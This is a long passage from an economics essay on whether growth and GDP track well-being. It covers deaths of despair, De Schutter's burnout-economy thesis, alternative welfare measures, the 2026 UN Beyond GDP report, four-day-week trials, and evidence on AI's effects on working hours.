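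Case and Deaton blame the deaths on a slow decline in working-class life. As good jobs for people without degrees disappeared, wages stagnated, fewer people married, and unions and churches lost members. The deaths rose steadily before, during and after the recession of 2007 to 2009, so the recession was not the main cause. There is some direct evidence that lost jobs mattered. After the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, suicides and fatal overdoses rose more in the counties most exposed to Chinese competition.

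The main objection is that drugs explain much of the increase. Overdoses accounted for more than half of it and followed the spread of prescription painkillers, then heroin, then fentanyl. In a 2018 paper, *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?*, Ruhm estimated that worsening local economies explained less than a tenth of the rise in overdose deaths. Abby Alpert and colleagues found that overdose deaths grew more slowly in five states that required strict paperwork for opioid prescriptions, where the maker of the strong painkiller OxyContin had marketed it less.

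Case and Deaton agree that drug companies made the crisis much worse. But they reply that graduates lived in the same country with the same drugs and rarely died from them, and that suicide and alcohol deaths rose too. They also argue, fairly, that Ruhm's test cannot capture a decline that took decades, because it uses changes in local incomes over a few years. Their comparison of graduates with others is weaker evidence, because people without degrees do more physical work and so had more reason to be prescribed painkillers.

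Recent figures suggest that the drug supply explains overdose deaths better than despair does. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, overdose deaths reached about 108,000 in 2022, then fell to about 80,000 in 2024, and provisional figures showed a further fall in 2025. Working-class life can hardly have recovered that quickly, so changes in the fentanyl supply and wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, are more likely reasons. Suicides stayed at about 49,000 a year from 2022 to 2024, so despair may still explain part of the long rise in deaths.

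Other rich countries also grew and lost factory jobs, but most had no comparable rise in these deaths, so growth alone cannot be the cause. The American case still shows that output per person can rise for decades while life gets worse for a large part of the population.

### De Schutter's "burnout economy"

Olivier De Schutter, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights from 2020 to 2026, argues in *The burnout economy* (2024) that the pursuit of growth produces mental illness. In his account, governments that put growth first encourage firms and workers to compete. Firms want flexible staff, so jobs become less secure. Governments also cut benefits and attach conditions to them to push people into work. Inequality makes people afraid of falling behind, a fear he calls status anxiety. The resulting stress leads to depression and anxiety.

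De Schutter accepts that growth raises life satisfaction in poor countries. His argument is mainly about richer countries, where he blames the rise in mental illness on "increased pressures towards higher productivity and the constant quest for more".

Rising inequality does not explain the timing of changes in mental health well. Income inequality in the United States rose in the 1990s, but mental disorders stayed about as common. Most of the estimated worldwide rise in depression and anxiety came after 2019, when the COVID-19 pandemic is a more obvious cause.

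### Insecure work and conditional benefits

De Schutter has good evidence that insecurity harms mental health. In a survey of 27,792 American shop and restaurant workers, those who learned their shifts only a few days ahead were more distressed than those with more than two weeks' notice. Distress was more strongly linked to unpredictable schedules than to low income. The survey cannot prove that the schedules caused the distress, because workers with other problems may end up in the worst jobs.

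Changes in benefits provide a better test. Between 2013 and 2018, Britain introduced Universal Credit in different areas at different times. The new system merged six benefits and attached strict conditions to them. Among unemployed people affected by it, the share in psychological distress rose by 6.6 percentage points, with no measurable gain in employment.

In Oregon, low-income people who received largely free health insurance in a randomised experiment had about a quarter less depression within a few months. The insurance was worth only $550 to $750 a year, and neither more mental health care nor better physical health seemed to explain the result. Ridley and colleagues think relief from worry about medical bills may explain it.

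The evidence that attaching conditions to payments weakens their effect on mental health is less clear. In a trial in Malawi, schoolgirls who received money unconditionally were 38% less likely to be distressed than the control group, while those who had to attend school to receive it were 17% less likely. In Wollburg and colleagues' pooled results, unconditional payments reduced depression and anxiety by 0.14 standard deviations and conditional ones by only 0.03. But unconditional payments tend to be larger, and Orkin and Ridley report that the difference is no longer significant after adjusting for payment size.

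De Schutter's argument is weakest where it links the pursuit of growth to insecurity. He does not compare countries or periods in which governments pursued growth more or less eagerly. Insecurity also rises when growth stops, since recessions cost people their jobs. The harm from losing a job also depends on benefits. In one study he cites, unemployed people had no significantly higher risk of depression if they received insurance based on their past earnings, but a much higher risk if they received welfare or nothing.

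### Inequality and status anxiety

De Schutter relies mostly on comparisons between places to support the claim that inequality causes mental illness. In a survey of 43,824 people in 23 European countries, for example, people in more unequal countries reported more symptoms of depression. Earlier reviews also found a link, though a weak one. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* cites a pooled analysis of nine studies with an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

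Nicolas Sommet and colleagues found no average effect in a much larger analysis, published in *Nature* in 2025. It covered 168 studies and more than 11 million participants, according to *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), an article from the LIVES Centre, Sommet's own research centre. The team asked other researchers for unpublished results, tried 1,536 versions of the statistical model, and repeated the analysis with Gallup data from up to 2 million people in more than 150 countries.

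Sommet and colleagues describe the average effect as "equivalent to zero", which is a stronger claim than saying they failed to detect an effect. To show equivalence, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and check that the whole margin of error lies below it. In *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality*, Sommet and Elliot (2022) had already reached the same conclusion about Americans' happiness and self-rated health.

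About 80% of the 168 studies had a high risk of bias, so the evidence on both sides is poor. Some groups and periods also differed from the average. Greater inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income populations and at times of high inflation, and with slightly better outcomes when prices were stable. These patterns come from secondary analyses, which are more likely to produce chance findings.

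The result is a serious problem for De Schutter's claim that inequality affects a whole population like a "virus". Redistribution could still help, however. The cash-transfer trials suggest that if a government took $1,000 from a rich family and gave it to a poor one, the poor family's mental health would improve, even if living in an unequal country does no harm in itself. Sommet draws a similar conclusion and recommends that governments concentrate on lifting people out of poverty.

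People do feel anxious about their status, but it is uncertain whether this makes them mentally ill. A survey of more than 34,000 people in 31 European countries found more status anxiety in more unequal countries, at every income level. In Norway, the happiness gap between rich and poor widened after 2001, when anyone became able to look up other people's incomes online. Neither result shows that more people became ill, and Ridley and colleagues found no similar causal evidence for mental disorders. If inequality increases status anxiety but not mental illness on average, the anxiety may be too mild to cause many disorders, or something else may offset its effect.

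### Growth itself and the sharing of income and risk

Most of the harm De Schutter describes depends on how a country shares income and risk. Governments decide whether unemployed people get reliable benefits, how much notice of shifts employers must give, and who pays for medical care. Two countries with the same growth rate can make different choices on all of these.

Two parts of the argument concern growth itself. First, more production can mean more pollution, as Finkelstein and colleagues' results suggest, although cleaner technology can weaken that link. Second, growth cannot give everyone a higher rank. In a 2025 lecture described in HEC Paris' *The Burnout Economy*, De Schutter argued that as countries grow richer, people spend more on goods they want mainly because owning them places them above other people. His argument resembles Keynes's point about relative needs, but it is not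 evidence that growth makes people ill.

De Schutter wants to pay for a stronger welfare state with taxes on wealth and pollution, so that it depends less on growth. That would address insecurity directly. If growth stopped and the rules on jobs and benefits stayed the same, unemployment would probably rise, and the people with the least security would suffer first.

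## 1989 to 2026: Measures proposed beside or instead of GDP, and their use

After Nordhaus and Tobin, economists tried three main ways to build a better measure than GDP. Some corrected the national accounts item by item. Others averaged income with statistics such as life expectancy. The most recent method is to estimate how much extra consumption would make up for a shorter life, less leisure or more inequality.

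### Adjusted accounts

The economist Herman Daly and the theologian John Cobb published the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare in 1989. It starts from what households consume:

index = consumption adjusted for inequality + unpaid housework + services of roads and household goods − spending that only repairs or prevents harm − pollution and lost farmland and wetlands − depletion of oil, gas and minerals + net investment

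In 1995 an American research group, Redefining Progress, turned this into the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI). It also adds volunteer work and subtracts the costs of crime, family breakdown and lost leisure.

To adjust for inequality, these indices typically divide consumption by a measure of how unequal incomes are, relative to a base year. Suppose that consumption per person rises from $20,000 to $22,000 while the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has everything), rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Adjusted consumption is then

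$22,000 × 0.40 ÷ 0.44 = $20,000

so the index shows no gain. The rule is simple, but nothing in economic theory says that a 10% rise in the Gini coefficient should cancel exactly 10% of growth.

Both indices for the United States rose until the 1970s and then stagnated while GDP kept growing. In 2013 Ida Kubiszewski, Robert Costanza and colleagues combined GPI studies of 17 countries that together held just over half of the world's population, and concluded that global GPI per person had peaked in 1978. Critics of growth often cite this result.

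The global estimate of the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) by Kubiszewski and colleagues is weak because the national studies behind it used different methods and covered different years. The Indian series, for example, began only in 1987. Kubiszewski and colleagues used GDP figures to correct for missing countries, but GDP cannot show what the GPI of those countries would have been.

The treatment of the environment is a bigger problem. The economist Eric Neumayer had already argued that the gap between such indices and GDP came largely from two assumptions. Several studies priced each barrel of oil at the cost of replacing it with renewable fuel and assumed that this cost rose by 3% a year, so the charge for the same amount of oil more than triples in 40 years. But solar and wind power later became much cheaper.

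The studies also counted the damage from past emissions again each year. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage over its whole time in the air, and a country emits a million tonnes a year. The correct charge is $100 million every year. Applying the $100 to all the carbon dioxide emitted so far raises the charge from $100 million in the first year to $1 billion in the tenth, although annual emissions have not changed. An index built this way will eventually fall in almost any economy that burns fossil fuels.

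The GPI also does not directly count longer lives as a benefit, and world life expectancy rose by about seven years between 1978 and 2003. So the 1978 peak is poor evidence that people's lives stopped improving, although the damage to nature that the index is meant to measure is real.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. Statisticians first convert each of these to a scale from 0 to 1. Take a country with a life expectancy of 72, adults with 9 years of schooling on average, children who can expect 14.4 years, and an income of $15,000 per person:

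health = (72 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) = 0.80

education = average of 9 ÷ 15 and 14.4 ÷ 18 = 0.70

income = ln(15,000 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(75,000 ÷ 100) = 0.76

HDI = (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.76)^(1/3) ≈ 0.75

The end points, such as 20 and 85 years of life, are conventions. Together with the equal weights, they determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, often with odd results. In a country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60, one more year of life raises the HDI as much as an extra $59 of yearly income per person. In a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, the equivalent is $6,500. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the HDI therefore puts a far lower value on the lives of the poor, which its designers surely did not intend.

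*Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, calls equal weights of this kind transparent but "essentially arbitrary". The HDI also leaves out inequality and the environment, though the UN publishes separate versions that adjust for them.

### Welfare in units of consumption

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, tried to take the weights from people's preferences. They imagined someone who will live the life of a random inhabitant of a country, without knowing whose. In simplified form, the value of that life is

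years lived × average of (constant + ln(consumption) + value of leisure)

The constant determines how much an extra year of life is worth. Jones and Klenow set it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth about $6 million, in line with estimates based on the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. Inequality lowers the measure because of the logarithm. If one person consumes $10,000 and another $40,000, the average is $25,000, but a random person's prospects are only as good as in a country where everyone consumes $20,000.

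They then asked by what factor all American consumption would have to change to make life in the United States as attractive as life in another country. The calculation for France in the mid-2000s is as follows.

| | Multiply by | France (United States = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | – | 67 |
| Smaller share of income consumed | 0.86 | 58 |
| Longer lives | 1.17 | 67 |
| More leisure | 1.09 | 73 |
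| More equal consumption | 1.11 | 81 |
| More equal leisure | 1.13 | 92 |

By this measure, the French were only 8% worse off than Americans, although their income was a third lower. A 2010 draft by Jones and Klenow put French welfare at 97% of the American level rather than 92%, and Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* cautions that the exact number depends on the model, even if the main results survived several changes of assumptions. Like Nordhaus and Tobin's figures for the Depression, the measure also counts unemployed people's time as leisure. This makes involuntary idleness look like a benefit, and France had more unemployment than the United States.

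Poorer countries usually do worse on this measure than on income because lives there are shorter and inequality is higher, as Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* explains. South Africa had 16% of American income per person but only about 7% of American welfare.

Welfare and GDP per person had a correlation of 0.98 across the 13 countries with detailed data, which is the best evidence for using GDP as a rough guide to living standards. For individual countries, however, the two measures typically differed by about 35%. A gap of that size hardly affects the ranking, because income in the richest of the 13 countries was some 75 times that in the poorest. GDP is good enough to show that people live better in Mexico than in Malawi, but it can mislead in comparisons between France and the United States.

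Part of the correlation also arises because consumption is both the largest component of the welfare measure and most of GDP. The measure leaves out pollution, crime and political freedom. Jones and Klenow add in an online appendix that it assumes today's death rates and working hours at each age will continue.

On changes over time, Jones and Klenow reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the GPI studies. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare in the countries they could follow grew by about 3% a year on average, a percentage point faster than income, mostly because people lived longer. Their measure counts longer lives and leaves out damage to nature, while the GPI does the reverse. Whether growth has improved welfare since the 1970s therefore depends partly on how much weight longer lives and damage to nature deserve.

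### The 2009 commission

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. In their 2009 report, they recommended that statisticians assess material living standards by household income and consumption instead of production, and publish how both are distributed. They also wanted official surveys to ask people how satisfied they were with their lives.

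The commission advised against a single index that combined present well-being with sustainability. It compared such an index to a car gauge that merged speed and remaining fuel into one number, which would be useless to the driver. Most governments that later adopted measures other than GDP followed this advice and published a set of separate indicators, known as a dashboard.

The commission's clearest effect was on statistics. The OECD began its Better Life Initiative in 2011, and official surveys of life satisfaction became common over the following decade. The commission's effect on budgets and laws is much harder to identify.

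### The United Kingdom's price for life satisfaction

In 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the national statistics office to measure well-being, and from 2011 a large official survey asked people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. In 2021 the Treasury explained how officials could use such data when comparing the costs and benefits of projects. The unit is the WELLBY, a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. The Treasury recommended valuing a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices.

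Suppose that a scheme for lonely pensioners costs £2.5 million and raises the life satisfaction of 500 people by 0.3 points for two years. The benefit is

500 × 0.3 × 2 = 300 WELLBYs

300 × £13,000 = £3.9 million

so the scheme is worth its cost. Without the WELLBY, officials might have counted only savings to the health service and rejected it.

The Treasury's figure of £13,000 for a point of satisfaction looks low compared with the research on income and happiness. Oparina and colleagues found a slope of 0.4 between individuals, which means an extra £750 a year raises the satisfaction of someone on £30,000 by only 0.01 points. At that rate, a whole point would cost £75,000. At their higher slope of 0.57, it would cost about £53,000. The less extra income raises happiness, the more a government should be willing to pay for other things that do. If these slopes are right, the Treasury's figure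 undervalues those things by a factor of four to six.

Officials have used the method mainly for sport, culture, loneliness and other matters without a market price. It can change whether a project passes, but there is little public evidence that it has moved large sums between departments. According to the United Nations (2026), Britain now tracks 59 indicators of well-being, and after the pandemic it gave more attention to inequality, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care.

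### New Zealand's Wellbeing Budget

New Zealand went further in its May 2019 budget, under Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern. Ministers used the Treasury's well-being framework to choose five priorities, including mental health and child poverty, and departments had to show how their funding requests would serve these priorities. The best-known result was NZ$1.9 billion for mental health over five years, including money for new services for people with mild and moderate problems.

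This was a real change in spending, but the budget method may not have caused it. A government inquiry had called for such services in 2018, and the governing Labour Party had campaigned on mental health. Psychological distress among adults rose in the following years, but those years included the pandemic, so the trend doesn't show whether the money helped.

In 2020 New Zealand's Parliament required governments to state their well-being objectives with each budget, and the Treasury to report regularly on the country's well-being. After the 2023 election, a centre-right government dropped the "wellbeing budget" name, gave priority to living costs and public finances, and later proposed to repeal the 2020 requirements. The framework is now used mostly for analysis. In May 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, New Zealand's delegate said on behalf of Canada, Australia and New Zealand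 that all three use such frameworks in advice to policymakers.

The UN expert group cites New Zealand's budgets as an example of how well-being measures gain lasting influence once they become part of ordinary government business. New Zealand is a weak example, because one election brought in a government that set the approach aside. Bhutan is a better one, because support for "gross national happiness" there does not depend on one party. Its delegate told the same meeting that survey results feed into national plans and the allocation of public money.

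### "Counting What Counts"

In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 14 experts, including Stiglitz, to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. The group's report, published on 7 May 2026, defines progress as "equitable, inclusive, and sustainable well-being" and proposes 31 indicators, almost half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

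| Part of the framework | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles: peace, human rights, respect for the planet | 5 | Conflict deaths, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, homicides, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Gini coefficient, women's hourly earnings relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

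The group treats sustainability as maintaining five kinds of capital: produced, human, social, institutional and natural. If a country cuts down a forest and builds a factory with the proceeds, its produced capital rises and its natural capital falls, but GDP counts only the output. The group also included emissions and biodiversity among the foundational principles so that gains in one kind of capital would not hide ecological damage.

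Life satisfaction is one of the 31 indicators. The data would come from Gallup's Cantril ladder, although the group wants governments to run their own surveys and rely less on a private company. Ladder scores follow national income more closely than answers to the usual satisfaction question do, so a country's well-being could appear to change simply because it switched from one question to the other.

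The dashboard has no indicator of mental health. The closest item is the share of people who felt lonely during "a lot of the day yesterday". The group calls mental health "central to lived experience" but says the dashboard's health and life satisfaction indicators do not fully capture it, and asks statisticians to develop better ones. This caution is understandable because estimates of mental disorders depend heavily on the method, but the group could still have included the suicide rate, which is already a Sustainable Development Goal indicator.

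Much of the other data is patchy. Only 18% of countries measure satisfaction with public services, and 26% ask whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. Fewer than half have figures on unpaid work, updated on average once every five years. In early 2026 the latest data on fine particles in city air dated from 2019, and the biodiversity series ended in 2014. Finance ministries, which get new GDP figures every quarter, cannot yet use the dashboard in the same way to guide yearly budgets.

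The group could not agree on a headline number to put beside GDP, but described two candidates. One is household income adjusted for inequality. In a simple version, a country with an income of $20,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.45, compared with a reference value of 0.35, would score

$20,000 × (1 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ $16,900

The other candidate would make further deductions for poor health, a poor environment and other shortcomings. Like Jones and Klenow's measure, it would base the weights on people's preferences. The group says researchers have usable estimates for health but not yet for some of the other items.

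Commentators mostly welcomed the report but disagreed about this gap. In the 13 responses that Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed, the most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators, though some writers feared that a single figure would defeat the purpose. United Nations University argues that scattered indicators tend to become secondary priorities and fail to steer decisions.

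### Talks between governments

The report has no force unless governments act on it. The expert group wants them to set up national dashboards by 2027 and the UN to publish a yearly report on all countries from the same year. At the first consultation, held on the day of publication, the UN recorded broad support for going beyond GDP and several disagreements about what that should mean.

One disagreement was over access to cheap loans. International lenders decide which countries get them based partly on income per person. A group of middle-income countries, represented by the Philippines, wanted the new measures to inform those decisions too. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not see this as the measures' main purpose, because other indices already exist for it. The small island states had spent years on an index of their vulnerability to shocks and did not want negotiators to reopen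 that work.

Delegates also disagreed about the indicators. Russia objected to "subjective metrics" and insisted that GDP remain the principal economic indicator. China preferred objective figures from official sources. If these views prevailed, life satisfaction, loneliness and trust could drop out of the dashboard. Pakistan questioned why peace, human rights and respect for the planet should rank above everything else, and warned against judging countries by environmental measures that could hold back their development.

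Spain, which co-led the talks with Guyana, then asked for written contributions and received more than 160. The resulting paper, circulated by the United Nations on 4 September, describes a limited set of comparable indicators that countries could adapt. Views remained divided on whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. Some governments have begun work without waiting for an agreement. Mexico, for example, has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its national institutions.

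The talks resumed in November, led by Spain and Malaysia. Their roadmap begins with detailed discussions by theme, followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. By early December the Assembly had not adopted one, so the 31 indicators remained a proposal. In October, the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* noted that governments still watched GDP more closely than any other number.

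### The case for growth as a goal

Better measures do not determine whether governments should try to increase output. Basu said in a statement from the United Nations (2026) that moving beyond GDP does not mean giving up economic growth.

One reason to want growth is that it raises tax revenue. A country with a GDP of $1,000 billion that collects 35% of it in tax raises $350 billion. If GDP grows by 2% a year for ten years, the same tax rate brings in $427 billion. Without growth, the government would have to raise the rate to almost 43% to collect as much. Ageing populations need more spending on pensions and care, and voters accept this more easily when their own after-tax incomes are rising.

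Growth also protects jobs. If productivity rises by 1.5% a year and output stays the same, firms need about 14% fewer hours of work after ten years. People could share the reduction by each working shorter hours, as Keynes hoped, but few countries can arrange that quickly. When output has stopped growing in the past, unemployment has usually risen instead.

The argument is strongest for poor countries. If income is $1,000 per person and the government collects 15% of it, the government has $150 per person each year for schools, hospitals, roads and everything else. That could not pay for a modern health service even if all of it went to health. The economist Lant Pritchett argues that countries with high national income nearly always meet their people's basic needs, and that few other countries do. The expert group also says growth has helped to lengthen lives, reduce infant deaths and expand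 education.

### The case against it

Critics reply that these are reasons to want tax revenue, jobs and health, which a government can pursue directly. In *When economic growth improves subjective well-being* (2026), Sarracino, Burger and colleagues argue that policy should put well-being first and create the conditions in which growth improves it, "rather than focusing on growth in the hope" that people will eventually benefit.

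The evidence on happiness supports this more for rich countries than for poor ones, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect of growth in either. Losing work or benefits harms people, which is also a reason to protect jobs and benefits directly.

The environmental objection, which does not depend on happiness data, is that more output has usually meant using more energy and materials. The expert group accepts that some economies have grown while their emissions fell, but says this has not happened fast enough to prevent severe damage. Making polluters pay, as Nordhaus and Tobin proposed, is a more precise remedy than slower growth, but governments that judge themselves by growth have a reason to keep pollution taxes low.

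The expert group also cites regions where GDP grew while other outcomes worsened. In Northern America, healthy life expectancy stagnated in the early 2010s and then declined, even before the pandemic. In Eastern Africa, biodiversity declined as output per person rose. These examples show that growth does not guarantee other kinds of progress, but not that slower growth would have helped. Drug overdoses, for instance, have causes that a lower growth rate would not have removed.

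The choice of measure matters most where growth conflicts with other aims. If a law gives everyone an extra week of holiday, GDP will probably fall, and a government that aims only at GDP will oppose the law however much people want the time off. That is a serious defect in a rich country. Growth conflicts with other aims less often where most people lack clean water or a secure income, so the case for treating it as a main goal is much stronger there.

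### Trading one aim for another

A government with several aims needs a way to choose between them. The expert group concedes that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse.

Suppose that a British region can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same. A road would raise the incomes of 100,000 people by £300 for a year, a gain of £30 million. A counselling service would raise the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.5 points for a year, a gain of 5,000 WELLBYs. On a dashboard, the road improves the income indicator and the counselling improves the life satisfaction indicator. To choose, officials have to decide what a point of life satisfaction is worth:

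£30 million ÷ 5,000 = £6,000

Above £6,000 a point the counselling is better, and below it the road is. At the Treasury's £13,000, the counselling wins easily.

A common unit such as the WELLBY makes the choice explicit, but it has the weaknesses of the satisfaction surveys it relies on. If people rate their lives more strictly as conditions improve, the WELLBY will understate lasting gains. It also gives no weight to future generations or to nature, except where they affect the satisfaction of people alive today. Jones and Klenow's method avoids satisfaction surveys but needs a price for a year of life, and the HDI's equal weights imply prices that few people would defend.

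Governments still have to make such judgements if they publish the indicators separately. If the region builds the road after weighing these two benefits, it has in effect valued a point of life satisfaction at less than £6,000.

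## 2022 to 2026: Four-day-week trials and the return of the leisure forecast with AI

GDP doesn't count free time, so researchers need other ways to measure how a shorter week affects people. Since 2022, many firms have given their staff an extra day off each week at full pay and let researchers survey them before and after the change. Over the same period, several business leaders predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would shorten the working week for everyone or make work optional.

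### The largest trials

A trial protocol, *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, describes the usual arrangement as "100–80–100". Workers do 100% of their previous work in 80% of the hours for 100% of the pay. Part-time workers are paid less when they work fewer hours, and people on compressed schedules work the same hours over fewer days.

To do the same work in 80% of the time, people must produce a quarter more per hour (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). An economy whose productivity grows 2% a year takes about 11 years to gain that much. The trials are based on the assumption that a firm can make this gain at once, for example by holding fewer meetings. The 30-hour bill of 1933 was instead meant to make firms hire more people.

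These are three of the largest trials. The figures for the first two come from the review *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*.

| | Iceland, 2015–20 | Britain, 2022 | Six countries, published 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2,500 | About 2,900 | 2,896 |
| Employers | Public offices, schools, hospitals and others | 61 companies | 141 organisations |
| Planned change | 40 hours to 35 or 36 | 40 hours to 32 | Five days to four |
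| Length | Three to five years | Six months | Six months |
| Comparison group | 354 workers | None | 12 companies |

Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues ran the six-country study, which covered the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. Schor is the economist who described the cycle of work and spend. Working time fell by about five hours a week on average, less than the eight hours in a full day off, so many people still did some of the fifth day's work, either on the other four days or on the fifth.

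Work-related burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a 1-to-5 scale, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a 0-to-10 scale, according to The Jerusalem Post. Workers also reported better mental and physical health. Workers at the comparison companies, which kept their normal schedules, showed no such pattern. Fan told Scientific American that stress fell, although the team had worried people would rush to finish their work and feel worse.

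Gizmodo reports that the gains were largest among people whose hours fell by eight or more. That suggests the free time itself helped, although people whose jobs became easier for some other reason might also have worked less and felt better. In *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, Dolan (2025) adds that better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do the job accounted for much of the improvement. But participants rated their own sleep, ability and burnout in the same questionnaires, so a better mood could have improved all three ratings.

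### What volunteers and questionnaires leave uncertain

The firms chose to take part, and according to HealthDay, the researchers acknowledged that they were already interested in a four-day week and may have treated their staff better from the start. The comparison companies help rule out changes that affected everyone, such as the end of the pandemic, as the cause of the results. But they can't show what would happen in firms that don't want a shorter week, or in a warehouse where output depends directly on hours.

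Participants also knew what the trial was testing, and those who hoped to keep the extra day off had a reason to answer favourably. In the British pilot, 1,967 of about 2,900 workers completed the first survey and 1,682 completed the last. Those who disliked the new schedule may have been less likely to respond.

Six months is also a short trial. People might get used to a free Friday, as they do to higher pay, and part of the pleasure may come from having a day off when friends do not. Iceland's trials lasted much longer and included hospitals and schools. Stress fell and people found it easier to combine work with family life, but the evaluation apparently did not adjust for other differences between the two groups of workers.

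The trials are good evidence that people in willing firms feel better with a shorter week, at least for a while. They provide less evidence about whether the average employer could afford one.

### Forecasts of a short week or no work

Keynes expected a century of growth to bring the 15-hour week. Some recent forecasters expect AI to do it much sooner.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | How people would share the income |
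|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase | Today's children will probably work three and a half days a week | Not stated |
| November 2023 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla and founder of an AI company | There will come a point when nobody needs a job | A "universal high income" |
| February 2025 | Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | Within ten years, people will not be needed "for most things" | Left open |
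| May 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | Perhaps a tax on AI companies' revenue |
| November 2025 | Musk | Work will be optional in 10 to 20 years | Money will eventually lose its importance |

The technology think tank ITIF (2025) cites Gates's remark as typical of elite opinion and expects something far more modest. Amodei's forecast, which Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) cite in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also included unemployment of 10% to 20%. Like Musk, Amodei expects machines to replace much human work, but people who lose their jobs are in a very different position from people who no longer need one.

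Dimon's forecast resembles those of the 1950s, in which people become more productive and take part of the gain as time off. Musk's forecast requires people to receive an income without working. Musk compared future work to growing vegetables at home, which some people do for pleasure although shops sell them.

Whether people work less as they get richer depends on where the income comes from. In the earlier example, Anna kept her 40-hour week when her wage doubled but cut it to 16 hours when she received $800 a week as a gift. By the same formula, with a gift of about $1,330 a week she would not work at all for $20 an hour. Whether work becomes optional therefore depends on who owns the machines, or on how much governments tax the owners and pay out to everyone else. None of these forecasters explained in any detail how the income would reach everyone.

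If people instead receive the gains as higher pay, past behaviour gives a rough idea of the wait. Boppart and Krusell found that hours fall by about 0.2% for each 1% rise in pay. A cut from five days to three and a half is a cut of 30%, so pay would have to rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ 0.7)^(1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 6

The next table shows how long this would take if pay kept up with productivity. ITIF puts American productivity growth since 2007 at 1.6% a year. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (2026) that he expects about 2.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

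| Productivity growth per year | Years to a four-day week | Years to a 3.5-day week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 70 | 112 |
| 2.5% | 45 | 72 |
| 10% | 12 | 19 |

At Furman's rate, Dimon's forecast would come true near the end of today's children's lives. At 10% growth, it could come true before many of them finish their education, but no large rich country has ever sustained that rate.

### Longer days in jobs exposed to AI

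The first studies of AI and working time do not show people taking more leisure. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe everything they did the previous day. They excluded the technology sector and compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a chatbot could help with. From 2022 to 2023, weekly working time in an occupation three quarters of the way up this ranking rose by 3.75 hours relative to one a quarter of the way up, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours. The effect appeared only in occupations whose normal week was under 45 hours.

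Jiang and colleagues also studied the whole period from 2004 to 2023, measuring exposure to AI by how closely AI patents matched job descriptions. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 when they followed changes within occupations. People spent less time socialising, relaxing and travelling, while their screen time hardly changed.

They offer three explanations. AI makes an hour of work more productive and therefore better paid, which is the substitution effect again. It also helps employers monitor staff. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more in those more exposed to monitoring technology when offices closed in 2020. Lastly, workers with little bargaining power may not receive enough of the gains to afford more time off. Hours increased more where a few employers dominated local hiring.

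The figure of 3.75 hours is hard to believe as an effect of chatbots alone. It is more than a tenth of the average working week in the sample, after a single year in which many people in exposed jobs had barely tried the technology. The study measures which jobs AI could affect, not who used it, and each person's diary covers only one day. The comparison is also relative, so the gap would widen if hours had fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects. The longer series may be measuring the spread of computers and smartphones in general, because its patents include touchscreen gestures and automatic text completion.

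### Time saved in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard identified who actually used chatbots by surveying 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours, then compared users with similar non-users before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

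Two years later, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the results rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved over an hour a day. Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they had done so before chatbots existed. In comparisons between occupations, like some of those by Jiang and colleagues, such older differences can easily look like effects of AI.

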